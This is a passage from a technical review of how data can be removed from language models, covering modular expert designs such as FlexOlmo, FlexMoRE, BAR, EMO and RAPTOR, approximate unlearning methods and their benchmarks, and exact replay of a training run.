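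Ai2's announcement, *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025), gives 0.7 percent as the rate for an expert module, but in the paper that is the rate for the whole merged model, where the router mixes the mathematics expert with others. Someone who downloads the weights could change the router to always use the mathematics expert. The specialist's 1.6 percent may therefore be a better guide to the risk of publishing an expert, although the specialist was an ordinary model trained on the same data, not the module an owner would upload.

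The researchers consider these rates a likely upper bound for their datasets. They say the mathematics data were the smallest set and the expert made three passes over them. But they report 20.3 billion tokens for mathematics and only 9.9 billion for Reddit. Training on Reddit for 50 billion tokens would mean about five passes, so text from that set could be easier to extract. An attacker could also try more than one opening per document or more than ten continuations.

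Even a low rate can matter for a large collection. If the rate were 1.6 percent for a million private documents, an attacker could recover 16,000 of them. Shi and colleagues consider the method suitable for owners who can accept a small leak, and recommend differential privacy when training on private or sensitive data. They do not report how differential privacy affects an expert's accuracy.

Ai2 published the experts for anyone to download. If an owner opts out, Ai2 can remove the expert from the official model but not from other people's computers, where training data could still be extracted from it. An owner who may later want to withdraw is safer if the provider keeps the weights private.

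### When removal is exact

Shi and colleagues state that removing an expert guarantees complete removal of its data. They give no formal proof, but a model merged without router tuning meets the conditions for deleting a source by dropping its part. The researchers finished the public model before any owner began training, and each owner's training changes only one expert and its router row. Removing that expert and row from every layer, along with any bias term, therefore leaves the model that the other owners would have produced on their own.

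Removing an expert fully deletes its owner's data only if no other part of the model trained on that data, a condition that applies to any partitioned model. This is hard to ensure for news articles, which appear all over the web, so the public model or another owner's expert may also have trained on them.

Deleting a single document still requires retraining the owner's expert. That takes 50 billion tokens of training, a twentieth of what the public model received, though SISA's slices could reduce the amount. The provider never had a copy of the owner's data, so the owner must still have the rest of it and be willing to repeat the training.

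### What router tuning leaves behind

The FlexOlmo models with the best scores use router tuning, and removing an expert and its router row from these models does not exactly delete the data owner's contribution. This follows from how the tuning works, not from an experiment.

The tuning uses only public text, but the owners' data help to choose it. Each owner trains a small classifier to distinguish 250,000 of their own documents from 250,000 public ones. The classifier picks out the public documents that look most like the owner's. After the merge, the provider trains the router on 5 billion tokens of public text, which include the documents selected by all the owners' classifiers. This training adjusts every router row, including the previously frozen public one.

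The news owner's data can therefore affect the mathematics row in two ways. They influence which public documents the tuning uses. They also shaped the news expert, which is part of the model during tuning, so its outputs affect the loss and the resulting adjustments to every other row.

In the earlier example, the mathematics expert had a score of 0.5 for a token from a news article. Suppose tuning makes the router rely more on the news expert for such text and lowers the mathematics score to 0.2. After the news owner leaves, the mathematics row still gives 0.2. Tuning without the news expert and its chosen documents might have left the score at 0.5 or raised it, since the other experts would have had to process the token without it. The remaining model therefore differs from one trained without the news owner, even though the news expert is gone.

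The trace is probably small, but exact deletion requires that none remain. With eight experts, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per row, the router has about a million of the model's 37 billion weights. It seems unlikely that anyone could recover a news article from the other owners' rows.

A provider can make deletion exact again by saving the original, untuned rows. After a deletion, it can either use those rows as they are or tune them again without the expert and selected documents of the owner who left. Tuning again takes 5 billion tokens, a tenth of what it takes to train one expert. It must start from the saved rows because the deleted data has already influenced the tuned ones.

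Using the untuned rows permanently would avoid the problem. In the eight-dataset test, this lowered the average only from 52.4 to 51.3, though the effect varied between tasks. Without tuning, the mathematics score rose from 48.5 to 52.1, while the score for a group of five question-answering and reading tests fell from 59.8 to 53.2.

It is less clear how much accuracy the model that Ai2 released would lose through an owner's clean exit, because the documentation is inconsistent. The released model has 33 billion weights and seven experts, omitting the one for educational text. The model card, Ai2's *Flex-public-7B-1T*, lists an average score of 39.3 without router tuning and 52.0 with it. If 39.3 is right, the untuned model is worse than the public model alone. But other documentation for the release gives 52.0 for the untuned version and 52.2 for the tuned one, which would make tuning almost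 unnecessary.

### Simulated data owners

In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues mostly used public data to stand in for closed datasets, and no separate organisations took part. A classifier picked out the news and creative writing from the same web collection that supplied the public data. The academic papers were open access. The Reddit posts were closer to a real case, because Reddit has restricted access to its data since 2023, but the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite them as exam-style questions and answers before training.

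This is a reasonable test of whether the experts work together, but a weaker test of whether real owners could use the method. The datasets ranged from about 10 billion to 200 billion tokens and covered distinct subjects, which helps the router tell them apart. A newspaper with a million articles of 1,000 tokens each has only 1 billion tokens, so training on 50 billion tokens would mean 50 passes over its archive and a greater risk of memorisation. Two newspapers would also have much more similar data than a news collection and a code collection, so the router might be less able to distinguish between their experts. Many of the same agency stories could also appear in both archives.

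Organisations outside Ai2 have since begun to build on the design. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how Danish Foundation Models, a project developing open language models for Danish, based its own architecture on FlexOlmo.

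## Later modular designs and whether removal stays exact

Removing an owner from an untuned FlexOlmo model is exact because that owner's training changed only the expert and router rows that are deleted. Four designs from 2026 also use experts, but only FlexMoRE, which makes them smaller, keeps removal as simple as it is in FlexOlmo. BAR also trains the weights that all experts share, EMO's experts specialise without source labels, and RAPTOR fine-tunes on private records under differential privacy.

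### FlexMoRE: smaller experts on the same frozen base

Every FlexOlmo expert has 4.33 billion weights, even when its owner's data require fewer, so the model soon becomes too large for ordinary hardware as more owners join. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), developed for the Danish Foundation Models project, replaces every expert except the public one with a low-rank adapter.

They made the adapters without any training. Starting from six experts that Ai2 had released, they subtracted the public expert's weights from each, which leaves the change that training on the owner's data had made. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits a matrix of changes into a sum of simple ones, ordered by size. Each simple change responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds one fixed pattern to its output. Keeping only the r largest gives an adapter of rank r:

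W_owner ≈ W_public + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The matrices in these experts measure 4,096 by 11,008, or about 45 million weights each. At rank 64, B and A together have 64 × (4,096 + 11,008) weights, or about 970,000. At rank 4,096 the adapter would be larger than the matrix it replaces, so 2,048 was the highest rank that saved any space.

The best rank depended on the task. The typical expert did best at rank 4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but at a rank between 2,048 and 4,096 on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning problems. Pirchert and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning is more complex and so needs more capacity. Perhaps recalling a fact depends on a few strong changes, while working through a problem combines many weak ones that a small adapter leaves out.

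Compression may also undo some of the damage that training did to FlexOlmo's specialists. They had become worse at most general tasks, and a low-rank expert stays closer to the public model. The Reddit expert had the lowest full-size score and gained the most from compression, at 7.1 percent. The mathematics expert lost 1.3 percent even at rank 2,048.

In the best model, each expert has its own rank, chosen by its results on nine multiple-choice tests:

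| Expert | Rank | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| News | 1 | about 1.5 million |
| Academic papers | 8 | about 12 million |
| Code | 64 | 93 million |
| Creative writing | 128 | about 186 million |
| Reddit | 128 | about 186 million |
| Mathematics | 2,048 | 2.97 billion |

Including the public model, this comes to 10.75 billion weights, under a third of the 33.27 billion in the FlexOlmo version. With four experts active, FlexMoRE averaged 47.18 across six groups of tests and the FlexOlmo version 45.46. However, the paper lists identical FlexMoRE scores for four and seven active experts on five of the six groups, which looks like a copying error. The results with two active experts don't have this problem, and FlexMoRE averaged 47.10 there, compared with 44.65 for the FlexOlmo version.

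However, none of the six groups tests writing news or code. A news expert with 1.5 million weights can hold very little of its training data, and these scores don't show whether it still makes the model better at news.

Removal works as it does in FlexOlmo. Each adapter depends only on its owner's expert and the frozen public one, and has its own router row. Pirchert and colleagues did not tune the router after the merge. They chose the ranks by testing each expert alone with the public one, so no owner's data influenced another owner's rank. The provider also has to erase the full-size expert it made the adapter from.

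As an exception, the design allows an adapter to build on another adapter instead of on the public expert, though the tested models do not do this. Suppose a weight is 1 in the public expert, 3 in a newspaper's expert and 4 in a magazine's. If the magazine's adapter builds on the newspaper's adapter, it stores only the difference of +1. If the newspaper then leaves and the provider attaches the magazine's adapter to the public expert, the weight becomes 2 instead of 4. The provider would have to recompute the adapter from the magazine's full-size expert.

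FlexMoRE is still a research design. According to Ai2, the Danish project's end goal is for users to download only the experts for the languages and subjects they need and run them on their own hardware. The project's releases so far are more conventional. *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models* (Lundgreen, 2026) describes the project's strongest model, Mimir, as an openly licensed model with one billion weights, and mentions no removable experts. In the University of Southern Denmark's *Danish language model project enters a new phase* (2026), Peter Schneider-Kamp, who leads the university's part of the work, says that the researchers can store and work on data from libraries and media organisations in their own secure computing environment. That may suit the data owners, but it differs from having each owner train an expert on its own computers.

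### BAR: experts that also change the shared weights

FlexOlmo covers pretraining, but a chat model goes through several more stages before release. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tried to make those stages modular too. Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), starts from a finished chat model with 7 billion weights and adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Each new expert trains in its own two-expert model, where the other expert is a frozen copy of the original feedforward network.

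The mathematics and code experts go through three stages, while tool use and safety need only the middle one. The later the stage, the more of the shared weights it can change:

| Stage | What happens | Shared weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Pretraining continues on up to 50 billion tokens from the domain | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model trains on example requests and answers | The embeddings and the output layer |
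| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely | All of them, including attention |

The embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent input tokens, and the output layer turns the model's final numbers into probabilities for the next token.

Morrison and colleagues unfroze the shared weights because keeping them frozen, as FlexOlmo does, failed. Tool use relies on special tokens that mark function calls, which the initial model had never learned. With the embeddings and output layer frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 scored by a model without tool-use training. Unfreezing them raised the score to 46.4. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward stayed flat while the shared weights were frozen. The researchers hypothesize that pretraining mainly adds knowledge,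 which feedforward networks can hold, whereas later stages change behaviour, including how the attention layers combine information.

After training, the four domain models have different versions of the shared weights. BAR averages these versions and puts the experts side by side. It then trains only the router, using 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples, drawn from every domain.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
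|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Full retraining | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

The overall score also includes knowledge, reasoning and chat. BAR comes within 1.4 points of full retraining, and nearly all of that gap is in code. It beats BTX, which trains a separate model for each domain before merging them, though BTX is better at mathematics and tool use. However, the chat score fell from 48.9 in the initial model to 38.7 in BAR, and BAR's overall score of 49.1 requires all five experts to process every token. With only two active, it drops to 38.8.

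Morrison and colleagues designed BAR to add and upgrade abilities, and it does this well. Replacing an older code expert with a newer one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed no other category's score by more than 2. The paper does not present BAR as a way to delete data, so the difficulty with removal is a side effect of the design and does not contradict the paper's claims.

### What a dropped BAR expert leaves behind

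Suppose a provider merges only a mathematics expert and a code expert. One attention weight is 1.0 in the initial model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics moves it to 1.6, and a separate run on code moves it to 0.8, so the merged model uses the average, 1.2. The provider then drops the mathematics expert and its router rows. The attention weight is still 1.2, but a model built without the mathematics data would have 0.8.

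The leftover 0.4 is half the distance between the two versions. With n domain models, the leftover is 1/n of the distance between the dropped model's weight and the average of the others. Adding experts makes the trace in each weight smaller but doesn't remove it. The router also keeps a trace, because training it on mathematics examples affected the rows of the experts that stay.

The average is easy to undo. The 1.6 came from a run that used no code data, so the provider can remove it: 2 × 1.2 − 1.6 = 0.8. Kuo and colleagues use the same subtraction to delete a user from a merged model. The subtraction requires a copy of the shared weights from before the merge, and those copies exist because the model card *BAR* lists the two-expert models as separate releases. The provider would also have to retrain the router from its original starting point, using only the remaining domains' examples.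 Together these steps would make the deletion exact, with a small fraction of the compute needed to retrain the experts.

This works only for data used to train a single expert. Morrison and colleagues mixed general fine-tuning examples into every expert's training, because experts trained only on their own domain lost much of their general ability. Deleting one of those general examples would require retraining all four experts.

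They did not test removal, but they built one of the models needed for such a test. Before they added the safety expert, the model with the other three experts scored 74.9 on safety. Exactly deleting the safety expert's own data should produce a model like that one, which still refuses many harmful requests, so the score should not fall back to the initial model's 51.3.

### EMO: experts that follow topics

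In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) train all the experts together on pooled data and let groups of them specialise. They object to assigning experts to fixed domains in advance because this requires labels for all the training data and limits what the model can learn. EMO has 128 experts, one of which processes every token. For each document, the router finds the experts with the highest average scores across the document's tokens, then selects each token's experts from that pool. Training requires document boundaries but no domain labels.

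The model learns to route documents on similar subjects to similar experts. Wang and colleagues found clusters for health, news reporting and US politics, whereas clusters in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model followed features such as prepositions and proper names. Someone who needs only one subject can therefore load just part of the model. Keeping the most relevant quarter of the experts lowered scores on tests for that subject by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered them by about 3. The same reductions lowered the ordinary model's scores by about 10 and 15 points.

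But no expert is trained on only one owner's data. A newspaper's medical articles help train the health experts and its election coverage helps train the politics experts, alongside everyone else's text on those subjects. Removing the health experts would discard what other publishers contributed and still leave most of the newspaper's influence in the model.

Dropping a whole topic is not exact either, because the attention layers, the router and the always-active expert train on every document. The pools are also larger than one would expect from the clusters. The training program draws each document's pool size at random between 8 and 127 experts so that the model works with subsets of any size, and the average pool contains more than half of the experts.

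Wang and colleagues suggest that a provider could switch off the clusters for gambling or adult content in an application for children, perhaps as an alternative to filtering the training data. Their experiments do not yet support this use, because they measured how well the model performs on a subject when the experts for that subject are kept, but not how well it still performs on that subject after those experts are removed.

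Another of their experiments comes closer to allowing deletion. They fine-tuned 32 of the experts separately and put them back into the full model, which improved it somewhat. If an owner's fine-tuning changed only those 32 experts, the provider could delete the owner's data by restoring the saved originals. But two owners with data on the same subject would probably need the same experts, and the second owner's training would then start from weights that the first owner's training had changed.

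### RAPTOR: an owner expert for each record

*RAPTOR* (Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models on private records. It assigns each record to one "owner" expert, the one to which the frozen router gives the most weight across the record's tokens. In a model with eight experts per layer, one hospital's records could have eight different owners, whereas FlexOlmo ties each expert to one data source.

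The design assigns each record to one expert to reduce privacy loss. Differentially private training limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise, and every further use of a record weakens the privacy guarantee. Because each record can update only its assigned expert, the experts train on separate groups of records, and updating all eight weakens the guarantee no more than updating one.

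The shared weights do receive private updates. The training program alternates between updating the shared weights on a sample of all the records and updating the experts in one chosen layer, each on its own records. The shared weights get 90 percent of the privacy budget. Dm and colleagues tested what each part contributes on four text-classification tasks. These are the accuracies in percent at ε = 8, the loosest of their three privacy settings:

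| Weights trained | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights only | 93.5 | 78.1 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| One layer's experts only | 68.8 | 35.6 | 49.7 | 64.5 |
| Both | 94.2 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

Training only the experts did little better than guessing on MNLI, which has three possible answers, and QNLI, which has two. This was a harsh test of experts, since only those in one layer could change and the noise was considerable. FlexOlmo shows that experts can learn a lot when every layer has them. In RAPTOR, though, nearly everything the model learns from the private records goes into the shared weights, so resetting an expert to its pretrained state would leave most of it in place.

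RAPTOR instead offers differential privacy's limit on each record's influence, with a very small allowance for exceptions. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. These are worst cases, and actual leakage was much lower. Dm and colleagues tried to identify QNLI training records with an attack set to wrongly flag 0.1 percent of records not used in training. It identified 3.00 percent of the training records after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.58 percent with RAPTOR at ε = 8, and 0.15 percent at ε = 1. After exact deletion, the attack should flag the deleted records at the same 0.1 percent rate as records the model never saw.

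The limit also covers only single records, but a data owner usually has many. For ten records at ε = 1, the factor grows to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For a publisher with thousands of articles, the guarantee provides almost no protection.

### Changing shared weights without losing exact removal

BAR and RAPTOR both get much of their performance from changing shared weights, but only BAR lets the provider remove one domain's changes. BAR trains a separate copy of the same initial model on each domain and averages the copies once, so the provider can later take one out of the average. RAPTOR updates a single set of shared weights on all the records in turn, so, as in any network trained on pooled data, the provider can't separate their effects later by subtraction.

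Exact removal therefore requires that each owner's training be independent of the others' and that the provider keep what it needs to rebuild the combined model, but the shared weights don't have to stay frozen. These requirements rule out some useful steps, such as a final round of reinforcement learning on the merged BAR model with problems from every domain. That might well improve how the experts work together, but the provider could no longer undo the averaging afterward.

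It is also uncertain how much the later stages of training need private changes to shared weights. BAR's evidence comes from one 7-billion-weight model, and the clearest failure involved tokens that the model had never learned. A provider could teach those tokens with public examples before any owner starts, then freeze the embeddings again. That might be enough for tool use, but it seems less likely to help with reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the attention layers apparently had to adapt during training. For that, each expert could have its own small adapter for the attention layers, which the provider would delete along with the expert. Morrison and colleagues tested neither option, and with adapters the model would also need a way to select which expert's adapter to use for each token.

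## Approximate unlearning in networks trained on pooled data

Unlike the designs described so far, approximate unlearning works on any model that has already finished training, as long as the provider can change its weights.

Approximate unlearning also allows requests that no partition of the data would fit. Someone may want a model to forget a person, a series of novels or instructions for making a weapon, and the relevant text may be spread across thousands of documents from different owners. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives the example of celebrities. Some may want a model to forget the family details on their Wikipedia pages, while others may want it to keep them, and developers can hardly predict these preferences before training.

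### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. The training program takes the text to be forgotten and moves every weight in the direction that raises the loss, which makes the text less probable. In symbols, it minimises the average of

log p(y|x),

where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x.

In the one-weight model, training on 4 and then 0 gave w = 1, and exact deletion of the 4 would give w = 0. Gradient ascent on the 4 with the same step size moves the weight to −0.5, −2.75 and then −6.125. It passes 0 on the first step, and each later step is larger. The loss provides no stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit.

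Language models fail in a similar way. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. The model soon loses all general ability, and its answers turn into gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the best time to stop varied from case to case, and they found no pattern. Most versions therefore add a second term to the loss to keep the model accurate on a sample of text it should retain.

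A high loss on the text means that the model now assigns it low probability, but the weights may still differ from those of a model trained without it, and Yu and colleagues' result on training order suggests that they usually will.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a modified form of gradient ascent that slows down as it succeeds. It comes from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it keeps only the rejected ones. Its loss is the average over the text to be forgotten of

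(2/β) · log(1 + (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β),

where p₀ is the probability before unlearning began and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Each update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

The multiplier is 1 at the start, when p = p₀. With β = 0.1, a common choice, it falls to about 0.67 when the answer has become a thousand times less likely and to about 0.18 when it has become ten billion times less likely. A 30-token answer becomes ten billion times less likely if each token's probability falls by only slightly more than half.

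Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes equivalent to gradient ascent.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that NPO's gentler updates remove the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does. NPO also gives no stronger guarantee, because its updates shrink once an answer is much less likely than it was before unlearning, whether or not a model retrained without the data would give it so low a probability.

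### Changing only part of the network

Some methods try to limit the damage by changing only the weights that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge. One way to find these weights is to select the modules, such as attention heads or feedforward layers, where the gradient of the forgetting loss is largest. The loss can be the same as before, but the rest of the network stays frozen. UNLEARN, described in Lizzo and Heck's survey, instead looks for a small set of directions in the weights that represent a task. It keeps the directions shared with similar tasks and removes the rest.

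Developers can also fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted text and subtract the resulting change from the original weights. This resembles Kuo and colleagues' exact method for merged models, but there the provider subtracts a change it added earlier. In pooled training, the text's contribution was never added separately, so the subtraction only estimates it.

All these methods depend on finding the right weights. Large gradients show which weights would most affect the model's answers if changed slightly, but other weights may also store what the model learned from the text.

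### TOFU and MUSE

Benchmarks for approximate unlearning use cases small enough for researchers to retrain the model and compare the results.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make these models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, using computation proportional to the amount of data forgotten. The retraining baseline is a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

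The benchmark's main measure of forgetting is based on the truth ratio. For each question, this is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer, so it is low if the model has learned the fact. A statistical test compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over all the forgotten questions. Its p-value is the "forget quality", and researchers commonly treat a value above 0.05 as success. A second score, model utility, combines results on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

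None of the unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tested in 2024 was effective. NPO did better later that year. With an added term for retained text, it was the only method to pass the 0.05 threshold for forget quality on 20 authors while keeping most of the model's utility. With careful tuning, it passed even for 180 of the 200 authors. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 for two authors, but the test for two authors uses only 40 questions, which provide little data for detecting a difference.

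Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They proposed six criteria, three of which concern the data's owner:

- **Memorisation:** given the start of a passage, the model should not continue it word for word.
- **Knowledge:** the model should not be able to answer questions about the text.
- **Membership inference:** nobody should be able to tell from the model's loss that the text was in the training data.

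The other three concern the provider, who needs the model to keep its abilities, cope with large deletions and handle one request after another.

The membership test measures how well an attack separates the forgotten text from similar text that the model was never trained on. MUSE reports the difference between the attack's scores on the unlearned and retrained models, as a percentage of its score on the retrained model. Zero is ideal. A result near −100 means that the forgotten text is still recognizable as training data. A large positive result means that it looks less like training data than text the model was never trained on, which also reveals the attempt to remove it.

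Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models with seven billion weights. Most reduced memorisation and knowledge to some extent, but only one avoided severe leakage in the membership test. Many also harmed the model's general abilities, and the methods worked poorly for large deletions and repeated requests.

### The best recent results

TOFU was still the standard test in late 2025, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025). *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of the strongest recent methods on both benchmarks. It starts from the observation that most words in a sentence carry little of its content. SHRED finds the half of the tokens that the model considered least likely, which tend to be names, dates and other specific details, and trains the model to stop predicting them while keeping its old predictions everywhere else. Keeping those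 predictions protects the model's general abilities, so the method needs no separate text to retain.

These are the results for the Harry Potter novels, where the text to retain is a fan wiki about the series:

| Model | Score on questions about the novels | Score on questions about the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.0 | 19.6 |
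| NPO with retained text | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| SimNPO with retained text | 29.8 | 51.2 |
| SHRED | 23.7 | 51.9 |

The target score for the novels is 28.9 rather than zero, presumably because the wiki describes the same characters and events. Gradient ascent scores far below the target. SHRED and SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) come close to it, but both also erase much of what the model learned from the wiki.

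On TOFU, SHRED made the model forget 20 invented authors while overall utility, an average, rose slightly from 0.63 to 0.66. However, the model lost some of the most closely related knowledge. The probability it gave to right answers about the other invented authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74, while for real authors it rose from 0.07 to 0.25. Hu and colleagues present the rise as a benefit, since fine-tuning on invented authors had crowded out knowledge of real ones. It may well be useful, but the retrained model scores 0.99 and 0.07, so SHRED moved the model away from the result of exact deletion on both measures.

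Repeated deletion requests further reduce a model's utility. When Hu and colleagues extended the deletion from 2 authors to 10 and then 20, utility fell by 0.08 with SHRED and by about 0.15 with NPO.

### Knowledge that comes back

Relearning is a stricter test of unlearning than asking the model questions. If the knowledge is gone, brief training on part of the deleted data should help an unlearned model no more than it helps a model retrained without that data. Hu and colleagues briefly trained several models on 40 of the 400 forgotten TOFU questions and measured how much the probability of the right answers rose across all 400.

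| Model | Rise in probability |
|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 0.05 |
| SHRED | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.47 |
| RMU | 0.67 |

RMU disrupts the network's internal signals on unwanted topics. Before this test, NPO and RMU seemed to have removed nearly all of the unwanted knowledge. SHRED resists relearning much better, but its rise is still three times that of the retrained model, which suggests that some of the knowledge survived.

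Deleted knowledge can also return without any training. Providers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that this can undo unlearning. At full precision, models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their abilities kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but at 4 bits per weight they kept 83 percent. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels matched the original text, with 100 for a perfect copy, and how well the models answered questions about the wiki.

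| Model | Copying, full precision | Copying, 4-bit | Wiki, full precision | Wiki, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on retained text | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |

This happens because these methods change the weights very little, to protect everything else the model has learned. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. At 4 bits, the stored values are 25 apart, so weights of 3 and 8 both become 0, and a change from one to the other disappears. At 8 bits, the values are about 1.6 apart and the change survives, which fits the finding that 8-bit storage made little difference. In the second row, rounding reversed the damage to the wiki scores along with the forgetting. The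 effect was weaker for some methods, such as gradient ascent plus training on retained text, where copying rose only from 0 to 17.9.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by making larger changes to a few selected modules. With gradient ascent, their method kept copying at zero in the 4-bit model, but the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 9.1 to 0. With NPO, it also kept copying at zero and harmed general knowledge much less, though the wiki score at full precision fell from 57.0 to 46.1. The researchers describe the results as very sensitive to the settings.

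### How the training text presented the facts

Wu and colleagues tested whether the way a model learns a fact affects how easily it can unlearn that fact. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies, writing each fact either as one sentence or in three wordings. Unlearning worked at least as well with three wordings as with one in 44 of 48 comparisons, though many of the differences were small.

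The arrangement of facts in the training text also affected unlearning. In another experiment, each training passage described one person's whole life, and the task was to forget some of the facts and keep the others. Wu and colleagues scored the trade-off so that 1 is ideal and 0.5 means that the model loses wanted and unwanted knowledge at the same rate. Most scores were close to 0.5. They rose by 0.02 to 0.13 when the task was to forget everything about certain people, so that no passage mixed wanted and unwanted facts. Writing each fact as a separate sentence within the passage also raised scores, by 0.09 to 0.14.

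Even methods that need no partition therefore seem to work better when the training text happens to be divided in a way that matches the deletion request. Wu and colleagues tested this only for fine-tuning, not for pretraining.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In mixture-of-experts models trained on pooled data, the router creates a further problem for unlearning. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that the text to be forgotten often goes mainly to a few experts that the retained text rarely reaches. If an expert processes a share a of the forgotten tokens and a share b of the retained ones, its gradient is

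−a · g_forget + λ · b · g_retain,

where the g terms are average gradients and λ sets the weight of the retained text. An expert with a = 40 percent and b = 2 percent gets strong pressure to forget and almost no protection. Raising λ twentyfold would balance that expert, but it would hold back all the others.

TRACE changes only the experts that the unwanted text activates unusually often, and gives more weight to retained tokens that reach them. It was tested on a Qwen model with questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on both tests below.

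| Method | Dangerous knowledge | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.9% | 59.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 28.1% | 32.2% |
| Gradient ascent with retained text | 25.6% | 23.0% |
| NPO | 25.8% | 24.8% |
| TRACE | 27.1% | 58.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving the other experts unchanged. Gradient ascent with retained text scored 57.3 percent on MMLU when it changed only the selected experts, before any reweighting.

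Xie and colleagues also applied TRACE to the Harry Potter novels in a model with 30 billion weights that had learned about them in pretraining. The score on questions about the novels fell from 45.8 to 10.7, and the wiki score rose from 62.5 to 66.0. This is closer to a real deletion request than a test on freshly fine-tuned models, but there was no retrained model to compare with. The paper gives the original model a perfect 0 in the membership test, apparently because that model was the reference. If so, a score near zero would show that the model had changed little and would not be evidence that deletion had succeeded.

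### Replaying the training run

An exact method can also keep a single network trained on pooled data. The method in *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) records everything needed to repeat a training run, then repeats it without the deleted examples. In the one-weight model, this means restarting training on the 0 alone.

During training, the provider saves checkpoints and logs the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rates and the points at which the weights change. When a deletion request arrives, it loads the last checkpoint from before the deleted example's first use and repeats the rest of the run. A blank example with zero weight replaces the deleted one, so the other examples keep their positions and random numbers. The loss has to be a sum over examples, because in an average the blank would change how much the other examples count.

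The method was exact in every test. X compared each replayed model with a separate run that left out the deleted examples, and every weight and stored optimizer value matched to the last bit. The largest model had 2.8 billion weights, and the deletion removed 1,013 of its 20,256 training records. Another test removed 400 TOFU questions from a Llama model. All the runs used one graphics processor and the same software for training and replay. They started from pretrained models, so the method could delete only the data added in later training.

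Replay, like SISA with equal-sized shards, is exact only for a fixed layout. When X closed the gaps left by deleted examples and regrouped the remaining ones, the weights differed. Retraining this way would be equally valid, but it is a different procedure.

The log itself is tiny, about 4 MB for the largest model compared with 11 GB for one checkpoint. The computation is the main problem. If m deleted records are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the provider has to repeat on average a fraction

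m / (m + 1)

of the run, even with a checkpoint in the ideal place. That is half the run for one record and 95 percent for 20. In the largest test, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original training 3,183. With five passes over the data, even one record would mean repeating about 90 percent, because it first appears during the first pass. Replay saves much more when the deleted data came late in training. One request for records near the end of a single-pass run required repeating only 41 percent of it.

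X also ran the TOFU test on the Llama model after exact deletion. Its forget quality was about 0.00000004, far below the 0.05 that counts as success. The benchmark's reference model came from a different training run, and the original model differed from it almost as much before the deletion. The original model was also trained with a very low learning rate, so it may have learned little about the fictional authors in the test. A model that has deleted the data exactly can therefore fail the test if the reference model was not trained in the same way.

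## NULLs: shared neurons plus neurons reserved for each source

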